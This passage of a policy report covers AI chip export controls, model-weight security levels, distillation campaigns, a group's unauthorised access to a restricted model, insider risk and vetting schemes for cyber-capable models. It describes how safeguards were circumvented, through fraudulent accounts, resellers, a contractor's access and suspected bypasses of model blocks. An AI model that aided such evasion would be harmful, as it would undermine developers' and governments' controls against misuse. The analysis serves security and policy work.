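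The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would let the United States sell more chips abroad, because it would no longer have to restrict whole countries to stop a few smugglers. That is plausible for smuggling, but officials would still need to check customers who rent chips.

### The Framework for AI Diffusion

The most ambitious attempt to combine these tools lasted four months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of the Biden administration, divided the world into three tiers:

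- Companies in the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips largely without a licence.
- Most other countries, including India, Poland, Israel and Singapore, could buy them up to a cap.
- China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of refusal.

The cap for a middle-tier country was about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. That many chips in one place could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. The caps would therefore have limited the size of a country's AI industry, but not stopped a determined country from training one frontier model of that period.

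Companies could get around the national caps in three ways. A buyer could use an exception to import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s (Faegre Drinker, 2025). A trusted operator from a middle-tier country could get an allocation separate from its country's cap. Operators from the United States and its closest allies could get one authorisation to build data centres in much of the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. American companies using this route had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. These limits favoured large cloud companies, which could spread their chips across many countries and still build a big site in each.

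The framework also required developers to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with an exception for companies from the 18 allies. Open-weight models were exempt. Licensing weights made sense alongside the chip caps, because a country that received the weights would need few chips to run them. But the threshold was the same as California's, and efficient models could fall below it in the same way.

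Many of the middle-tier countries were American allies, and they objected. The top tier included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members. The European Commission complained about this division, under which a company in Warsaw would have faced limits that one in Berlin would not, although both trade in a single market. Nvidia argued that the caps would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. Officials said the framework would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The text stayed in the federal regulations until the rule of November 2026 removed most of it, including the control on weights.

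No general scheme has replaced the framework. In individual deals, officials have demanded many of the security measures and customer checks that it would have required, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The United Arab Emirates got more favourable treatment in July 2026. The five countries that came under licensing in November are now in something like the old middle tier, but without a published cap. Negotiating individual deals gives Washington more room to bargain and spares most countries a formal ranking, but it makes data centres harder to plan because a country can't tell in advance how many chips it will be able to buy.

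### Smuggling, prosecutions and rented chips

Smugglers have got past the controls, though estimates of how many chips they have moved vary widely. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their middle estimate of 140,000 would be enough for four simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each, while the lowest would not be enough for one.

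Court cases give firmer evidence of particular schemes. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and one businessman had pleaded guilty. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an established American server maker, with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). If the charge is true, checks on unknown middlemen would not have been enough to prevent the diversion.

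Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how renting and smuggling can overlap. It rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, and officials suspect it of also diverting chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 amid scrutiny of his ties to one of its former executives.

Large companies have reason to fear the bureau's fines because they have valuable businesses to protect, but a front company set up to move one shipment can close instead of paying. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, the maximum the law allowed, over unlicensed shipments. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, paid $140 million in 2025 after selling to an alias of a Chinese military university.

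Enforcement is getting more money. The bureau received a $44 million increase for 2026 and has asked for another $215 million, which would more than double its enforcement team, according to Miller & Chevalier. In May the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), an announcement from Senator Mark Warner's office. Rewards may help most in cases involving insiders, who know about sales that inspectors don't see.

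### Whether the controls slowed China or helped its chip industry

The best evidence that the controls have slowed China is how few chips it can put in one place. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, was the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but it is held back because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

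A comparison of two sites can't measure the gap between two countries, and American companies might have spent more on data centres even without the controls. An estimate of a Huawei site would also miss rented and smuggled chips. Still, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

Critics reply that the controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. DeepSeek is now a Huawei customer. In December 2026 the company said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. It also published the software it uses to run models on these chips, which makes it easier for others to switch to Huawei. Beijing denounced the bills now attached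 to the defence package as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

It is unclear how much the controls contributed to Huawei's progress. China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before 2022, and would probably have continued without the controls, because it did not want to depend on American suppliers. The controls made that effort more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. They also made the effort harder, since the United States and its allies restrict the machines that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips in large numbers.

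Both readings can be right, because one concerns running models and the other concerns training them. Running a model takes few chips, so Huawei can already supply much of what a service like DeepSeek's needs. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, so Huawei's low output limits training most. Selling H200s to China, as the January policy allows, may win back some of Huawei's customers, but it also eases the shortage that has held Chinese developers back most.

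## Securing the models that approved organisations hold

Limits on chips do little to stop a thief from using a trained model, because its weights can run on a single server. An approved list therefore works only if outsiders can't take what the approved organisations hold. Outsiders might steal the weights, learn the methods used to train the model, or collect enough of its answers to train an imitation.

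Weights are the most valuable target because they contain the results of all the computing, data and research that went into the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, noted that training GPT-4 reportedly cost 78 million dollars, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The one advantage for defenders is that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which makes them much harder to smuggle out than an idea.

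### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
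| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Two-step login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encryption, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Few people with access, software that hinders copying, monitoring of staff |
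| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Isolated network, highly trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, applied without gaps. At SL3 the developer has to assume an attacker may already be inside, and at SL4 it no longer relies on software alone to protect the most important points.

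The limit on outgoing data at SL4 relies on a model's answers being much smaller than its weights. A server that holds 1,000 gigabytes of weights and produces 3,200 tokens a second sends out about 13 kilobytes of text a second. If the hardware let out no more than that, a thief would need about two and a half years to extract the weights. But if a mass-market service ran 3,600 such servers, a thief who could use all of that capacity would need only about six hours. These limits therefore suit a model with few users better than one with millions. RAND's experts disagreed about them, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

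The experts disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of organisations that hold a copy. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 2% chance of losing its copy in a given year. With 100 holders, the chance that at least one copy gets out that year is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. This is a strong reason to let approved organisations use a model through the developer's service instead of giving them the weights.

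### How well developers protect their weights

Leading developers don't publish which of these levels they meet. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would fail even SL2. The speaker expected this to become less common.

Companies' public commitments give some idea of the security they are aiming for. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger security for its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on the data that can leave the systems holding its weights. The measures were meant to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers, which puts the target near SL3. The same year the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that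 could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for not committing to any specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Either company may have done more than it promised, or improved its security since.

Outside reviewers agree that no developer is ready to withstand attacks by a determined state. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judged that frontier developers' security falls far short of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* likewise states that current best practice does not reach SL5. The task force brings together security staff from AI companies, data centres and government. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (March 2026), aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

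A leading intelligence agency could therefore probably steal a restricted model today if it made this a high enough priority. The theft would defeat a restriction meant to keep the model from that state, but not necessarily one meant to keep it from criminals, because a state that stole a powerful hacking model would have good reason not to share it.

### What the highest level would cost

IFP estimated that full-scale SL5 data centres would need "tens of billions" in funding, as part of a government effort lasting two or three years. That is a lot for a single developer but not for the industry, since Anthropic's computing alone now costs nearly 10 billion dollars a quarter. According to IFP, companies have not invested because each bears only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind its rivals if it alone paid for security. A licence condition would deal with the second problem,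 at least among companies in the same country.

Spending more can't easily speed up some of this work. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for some of the protection they need, and that commercial chips aren't designed to resist an attacker who can physically reach the hardware. Chipmakers need years to add these protections. The task force also doubts that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

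The burden on research could be larger than either, though nobody has measured it. Under the draft standard, staff would work on a network with no outside connections, and systems that touch the weights would run only code that the developer had tested and signed. Each set of these systems would have to be in one building. Large data transfers between buildings would go by encrypted disk, which might make it impossible to spread a training run over several sites. The draft suggests that some kinds of training could work if sites exchanged updates once a day, but calls this speculative.

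An isolated network also can't serve customers over the internet. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that developers needed new technology before they could offer a model to customers at that level. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly considering a company close to automating its own AI research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access. For now, then, SL5 is a goal for models used only by their developers, and a model offered to approved customers has to be secured at a lower level.

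### Losing the methods

Securing a model's weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to training methods and other technical know-how. Some of the most valuable methods are short enough to give away in a phone call or at a party. The 20 experts consulted for the paper thought that even amateurs could exploit careless conversations and former employees.

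A stolen method is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers. But it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. If better algorithms continue to halve the compute needed for the same result every eight months, a company that acquired a year's worth of methods could do the work of a 32,000-chip training run with about 11,000 chips. Chip controls and secrecy therefore depend on each other, because leaked methods let a country do more with the chips it has.

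Researchers also publish methods deliberately. Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. Companies have become more secretive since then, but their staff still change jobs. Most of these companies are based in California, which doesn't enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Departing researchers take their experience with them, and some also take documents, though they aren't allowed to. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

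The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the second of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' five levels, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. The fourth level adds strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of what staff publish, and a duty to report relationships. At the fifth, researchers would do all sensitive work on site, might live there, and could not move between the most secret projects. AI research often advances by combining ideas from different projects, so these rules could slow the work they protect. The experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures were costly and necessary against top state attackers, but they did not agree on whether the secrets justified these measures.

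### Distillation

A company can also train its own model using a stronger one that it has never held. It can write many prompts, collect the stronger model's answers and train its own model to give similar ones. It can also have the stronger model grade its model's work, then use the grades as rewards in training. Developers routinely use these methods, known as distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

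In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported such campaigns. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

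The reported numbers then grew. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of taking about 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September it attributed 151 million exchanges to an Alibaba campaign and accused seven Chinese developers in total, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

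Even the largest campaign would have cost little compared with developing a leading system from scratch. If each of its 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, at an assumed price of 25 dollars per million tokens, the answers would have cost about 7.5 million dollars. Distillation doesn't replace all of the development work, because the copying company still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it.

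The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest accusations in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and called distillation the core of those companies' AI development. Anthropic had first released Claude Fable 5 only in June, but the agencies said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from it to train its own Kimi K3 model.

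There is reason for some caution about these claims. The advisory dates DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of the models DeepSeek copied includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites Tian Feng, a former head of research at the industry institute of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. He says that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. Distillation is indeed common, but that doesn't answer the charge of fraudulent accounts.

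Counts of exchanges also don't show how much ability passed from one model to the other. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of two copies of a smaller model, one trained by trial and error and the other on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. On a difficult American school mathematics contest, the first scored 47% and the second 72.6%, against 79.8% for R1. Distillation therefore closed more than three quarters of the gap between the first copy and R1. However, mathematics problems have short answers that are easy to check, so the result may not carry over to long tasks such as breaking into a network. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accepted that copies made by foreign companies don't match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). EconoTimes'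 *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much China's wider AI industry depends on distillation.

Even partial copying weakens a restriction that leaves the model open to many customers. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, but the accused companies reached it through resellers and false accounts. Quotas for each customer don't solve this, because sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 each, which an ordinary programmer could reach. Developers have to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts about the same narrow skill.

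Blocking dangerous questions doesn't fully prevent copying either. The campaigns that Anthropic described mostly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Those are general skills, and Mythos Preview became good at hacking as similar skills improved. A company could copy them without asking any questions about hacking, and the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

The US agencies recommended that developers watch for suspicious use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Altered answers would make copying less useful, but a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it. Congress is also considering sanctions. In April, a House committee approved a bill that would require the government to publicly list the companies responsible for copying and allow it to penalise them, according to Just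 Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI models.

A short list of customers makes direct copying much easier to spot, but it doesn't stop anyone from buying a customer's past conversations with the model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as the harder route to close. The developer sees nothing unusual, because the original conversation was genuine. Approved organisations would therefore have to protect their records of the model's answers as well as their logins.

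### Unauthorised access to restricted models

Several known leaks began with people or organisations a developer had trusted. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers it had approved, and a copy was on the open internet within about a week. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. RAND cites both cases in its count of one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time.

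In April 2026, a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cited a Bloomberg report. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access about two weeks later. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment.

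The group used the model without taking its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. Even so, people who seem to have been mainly curious got past the list on its first day, though it was meant to keep out capable attackers. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of the access, which suggests that its monitoring had not caught the group.

### Insiders at approved organisations

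Suppose a government approves 100 organisations, each with 500 people who use the model. If one person in 10,000 misuses that access each year, the expected number of cases is

100 × 500 × 1/10,000 = 5 a year.

The chance of a year with no cases is under 1%. The rate is invented, but the calculation shows that someone on a long list will probably misuse the model even if nearly everyone on it is honest. Misuse is much less likely when the list is short and the restriction is brief. With 20 customers of the same size, over the twelve days that OpenAI's list lasted, the chance of a single case would be about 3%.

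The harm depends on what the insider can reach. If an insider lets a friend use a login, the developer can end the problem by closing the account, but nobody can reverse the harm once an insider has copied the weights. A single person may be enough to cause that harm, as with the anthrax letters. The draft SL5 standard therefore requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, so that a dishonest employee would need to recruit or deceive a colleague.

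No company could apply that rule to the everyday questions of 50,000 users, so it has to rely on monitoring. To bring the number of harmful cases down to one a year, monitoring must catch four in five before they do harm. Background checks can lower the rate of misuse, but even halving it would leave an average of two or three cases a year.

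## Choosing who may use a restricted model

Monitoring only catches people who already have access, so someone must first decide who gets it. Developers have made most of these decisions, though the US government approved some of the recipients in 2026.

### How an applicant gets approved

Security professionals apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* when Claude blocks legitimate work, such as checking whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. People who only want to review code or patch known flaws don't need to join. The programme has had three tiers since October 2026.

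| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Writing exploits, attacking systems with the owner's permission | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

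Applicants start by proving who they are. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks make it harder to use an invented identity, but a criminal with a genuine passport would pass them.

An applicant's purpose is harder to prove. For Defense Access, applicants describe their security work and accept the terms. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence that it can check independently, such as a testing firm's industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent document such as a client reference. For Specialized Access, applicants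 must list what they can't do at the Red Team tier, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

Members must also protect their accounts. At the Red Team tier, the required measures include phishing-resistant logins, controls on outgoing network traffic and background checks. The organisation attests that it has these in place, so Anthropic partly relies on its word.

Approval normally covers only work on the member's own systems. A security company that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service, and its clients can't prompt the model or see its raw output. OpenAI's contract for its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, also forbids customers from sharing their credentials or reselling access without written consent. Without such rules, one approved reseller could give access to thousands of people nobody had checked.

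Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain data from their use of the model so it can look for misuse. It exempts some organisations, which makes misuse there harder to detect. Both companies can withdraw access at their own discretion. Anthropic lets a refused applicant reapply after seven days, but its rules don't provide for an appeal to anyone outside the company.

### Project Glasswing

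Anthropic began with a much shorter list for Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. In April 2026, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Both groups could use the model to search their own and open-source code for flaws and to stage attacks on their own systems, and they shared up to 100 million dollars of free usage.

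In June Anthropic expanded the group from about 50 members to about 200, adding organisations from more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In October Anthropic moved the existing members into its Specialized Access tier.

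Some of the flaws Anthropic found with the model before the launch were very old. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers have patched both.

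It is less clear how many flaws the members fixed. Anthropic wrote in June that patching had become the bottleneck, so the number of flaws members found is weaker evidence of a benefit than Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms.

The patches show that the flaws were real, whatever Anthropic's motives for restricting the model. The software developer Daniel Stenberg, quoted by Gizmodo, called the restriction an "amazingly successful marketing stunt", and it did bring the company publicity.

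### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI opened its scheme to individuals as well as organisations from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone who wants to fix them or exploit them. The company's filters often couldn't distinguish the two, so it refused fewer requests from people who verified their identity. According to Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, they did this with a photo of a government ID. OpenAI offered more permissive models by invitation.

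By April OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it argued for clear criteria and automated checks, and said it was not practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Yet it limited its new GPT-5.4-Cyber model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating organisations. Eight were banks or investment firms, and nearly all the rest were technology or security companies. OpenAI's list at the top level looked much like Anthropic's, but the company also admitted many more people at lower levels.

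OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what each level of access allowed. The public version of GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote one and tested it on a practice server, but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, prepared the live attack too.

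In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers of its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test on advanced requests, such as getting around a login system. The public version of Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol under Daybreak Blue 2.0%, and Red's GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the filters made little difference here because Sol itself still refused. The test doesn't cover the everyday defensive work that Blue is meant for.

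At first, members of the Red tier gained permission more than ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting flaws. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, was more capable, and OpenAI released it in November to a select group of Red customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the new model produced working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for Sol, and found 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla began fixing.

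OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits also used OpenAI's models to repair open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, by August they had reported 858 findings in 41 projects and produced 263 patches, and maintainers had accepted 143 of the patches. That is one accepted patch for every six findings, although a patch can fix more than one flaw and maintainers may accept more later. These results come from OpenAI and its partner, so they don't show what thousands of verified members achieved.

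### How many people a check wrongly refuses

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for access and 10 of them are malicious. A check catches 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. It therefore admits

10 × 0.20 = 2 malicious applicants

and refuses

9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 legitimate ones.

Only 8 of the roughly 508 people refused are malicious, or about one in 63. Legitimate applicants outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so even a check with a small error rate wrongly refuses many of them.

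A stricter check admits fewer attackers, but usually refuses more honest people for each attacker it stops. The rates in this table are invented, and the numbers of people are averages.

| Check | Malicious applicants caught | Legitimate applicants wrongly refused | Malicious admitted | Legitimate refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50% | 1% | 5 | 100 |
| Moderate | 80% | 5% | 2 | 500 |
| Strict | 95% | 20% | 0.5 | 2,000 |
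| Very strict | 99% | 40% | 0.1 | 4,000 |

Moving from the light check to the moderate one causes about 130 more wrongful refusals for each attacker stopped. Moving from moderate to strict causes about 1,000, and from strict to very strict about 5,000. Some of the people refused would have fixed software that millions of others use. Past a certain point, a stricter check can therefore leave the public less safe.

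Appeals improve this trade-off because a reviewer can spend far more time per applicant on 508 refused applicants than on 10,000 new ones. Suppose everyone refused by the moderate check appeals, and the reviewer approves 90% of the legitimate applicants and 10% of the malicious ones. Wrongful refusals fall from 500 to about 50, while malicious admissions rise from 2 to 2.8. Both numbers are lower than with the light check.

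Allowing unlimited new applications, each judged without reference to the last, is much riskier. If a malicious applicant had an independent 20% chance of approval each time, they would have about a 67% chance of being approved at least once in five attempts. With a seven-day wait between attempts, all five could take little more than a month. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing each application with earlier ones. An appeal should therefore reopen the old file, so that honest applicants can add new evidence without dishonest ones benefiting from repeated attempts.

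Verification can serve as an appeal against an automatic block. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access if the company's safety measures had limited their accounts. The security site AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. One case cannot show how often the company wrongly refuses people. The number of attackers admitted is even harder to measure, because a careful attacker may never be caught.

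### Restricting the whole model or only its dangerous functions

A developer can restrict the whole model to users it has approved, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It can also release the model widely with the dangerous functions blocked, then unblock them for vetted users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September, limiting the model's security uses to defence and opening advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026).

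Developers usually block functions by training the model to refuse certain requests and by running classifiers, which are separate programs that look for signs of misuse and can stop a suspicious exchange. Vetted users may get looser classifiers, a model trained to refuse less, or both.

The main advantage of blocking functions is that most people can still use the model. A programmer or a medical researcher gets nearly all of its benefits, and the developer only has to vet people who need the dangerous functions. In the break-even rule, this reduces the forgone benefits (B) but raises the remaining harm (H2) if users get around the blocks.

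On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos-level hacking abilities to the public, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Fable 5 came out a week later. It avoided part of the problem by blocking all security work that could serve either attack or defence, which is easier than telling attackers from defenders. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the US still issued its directive against the model three days later, partly because of a suspected way round the safeguards.

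Broad blocks also stop honest users. By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic warns that even approved members may find permitted work blocked.

Restricting the whole model keeps outsiders from probing its safeguards and gives the developer fewer users to monitor. It also suits a model whose abilities nobody fully understands yet, because a developer can't block an ability it hasn't discovered. But everyone else loses access to the model, even for work that has nothing to do with hacking. The case for withholding a whole model is therefore strongest in the first weeks, while the developer and a few defenders test it. After that, the developer should have to show that its blocks are too weak if it wants to keep everyone else out.

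A developer can also share a model's results without giving people access to the model. Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to run Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which scans their code and suggests patches but doesn't let them ask the model for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved partners, including Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, can use the company's models on behalf of clients who never get access themselves.

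This could help many organisations that would never pass vetting, but a list of flaws is useful to an attacker too. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns. That limit is hard to enforce for open-source software, which anyone can copy into their own project.

### Who is missing from the first lists

Companies like Microsoft are a sensible place to start, because their fixes reach many users and they have the staff to handle thousands of reports. But the first lists left out many organisations that attackers target. Anthropic admitted that power, water and health care were poorly represented in its first group, and none of the 17 organisations that OpenAI named in April was a hospital or a utility.

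Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had 200 members in June, which is one in a thousand of those who will need them, even if the total is only 200,000.

A hospital without access may lose less than it seems, because it rarely writes the software it runs. It mostly needs other companies to find the flaws and its own staff to install the patches. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers lose more, because finding and fixing flaws is their work. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, points out that vetted companies depend on open-source projects that have no corporate security budget. When these companies use a powerful model to search those projects for flaws, a few volunteers may have to deal with all the reports.

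The newer rules help some of these people. An individual can get Anthropic's Defense Access by passing an ID check and describing their work. But a lone researcher who writes exploits can't apply for Red Team Access, and a new two-person firm with no accreditation or CVE credit would have to wait until its registration was a year old. OpenAI accepts individuals for both Daybreak tiers, and since September has required them to use hardware security keys. This is better for independent researchers, provided OpenAI can monitor them as well as it monitors organisations.

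Both developers also offer financial help. In August, Anthropic set up a fund with 35 million dollars in credits for open-source security. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised 1 billion dollars in subsidised access, training and support to defenders of essential services. Those eligible include local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Credits pay for usage, but a small water company may still have nobody with time to use the tools, so the training and support could matter more.

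RUSI, a British security think tank, asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access. Anthropic has since published fairly clear criteria for its lower tiers, but a refused applicant can still turn only to Anthropic. The company suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals, and it would have no commercial interest in which security firms got the best tools, but it would need to see the evidence behind each refusal.

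## How the United States restricted frontier models in 2026

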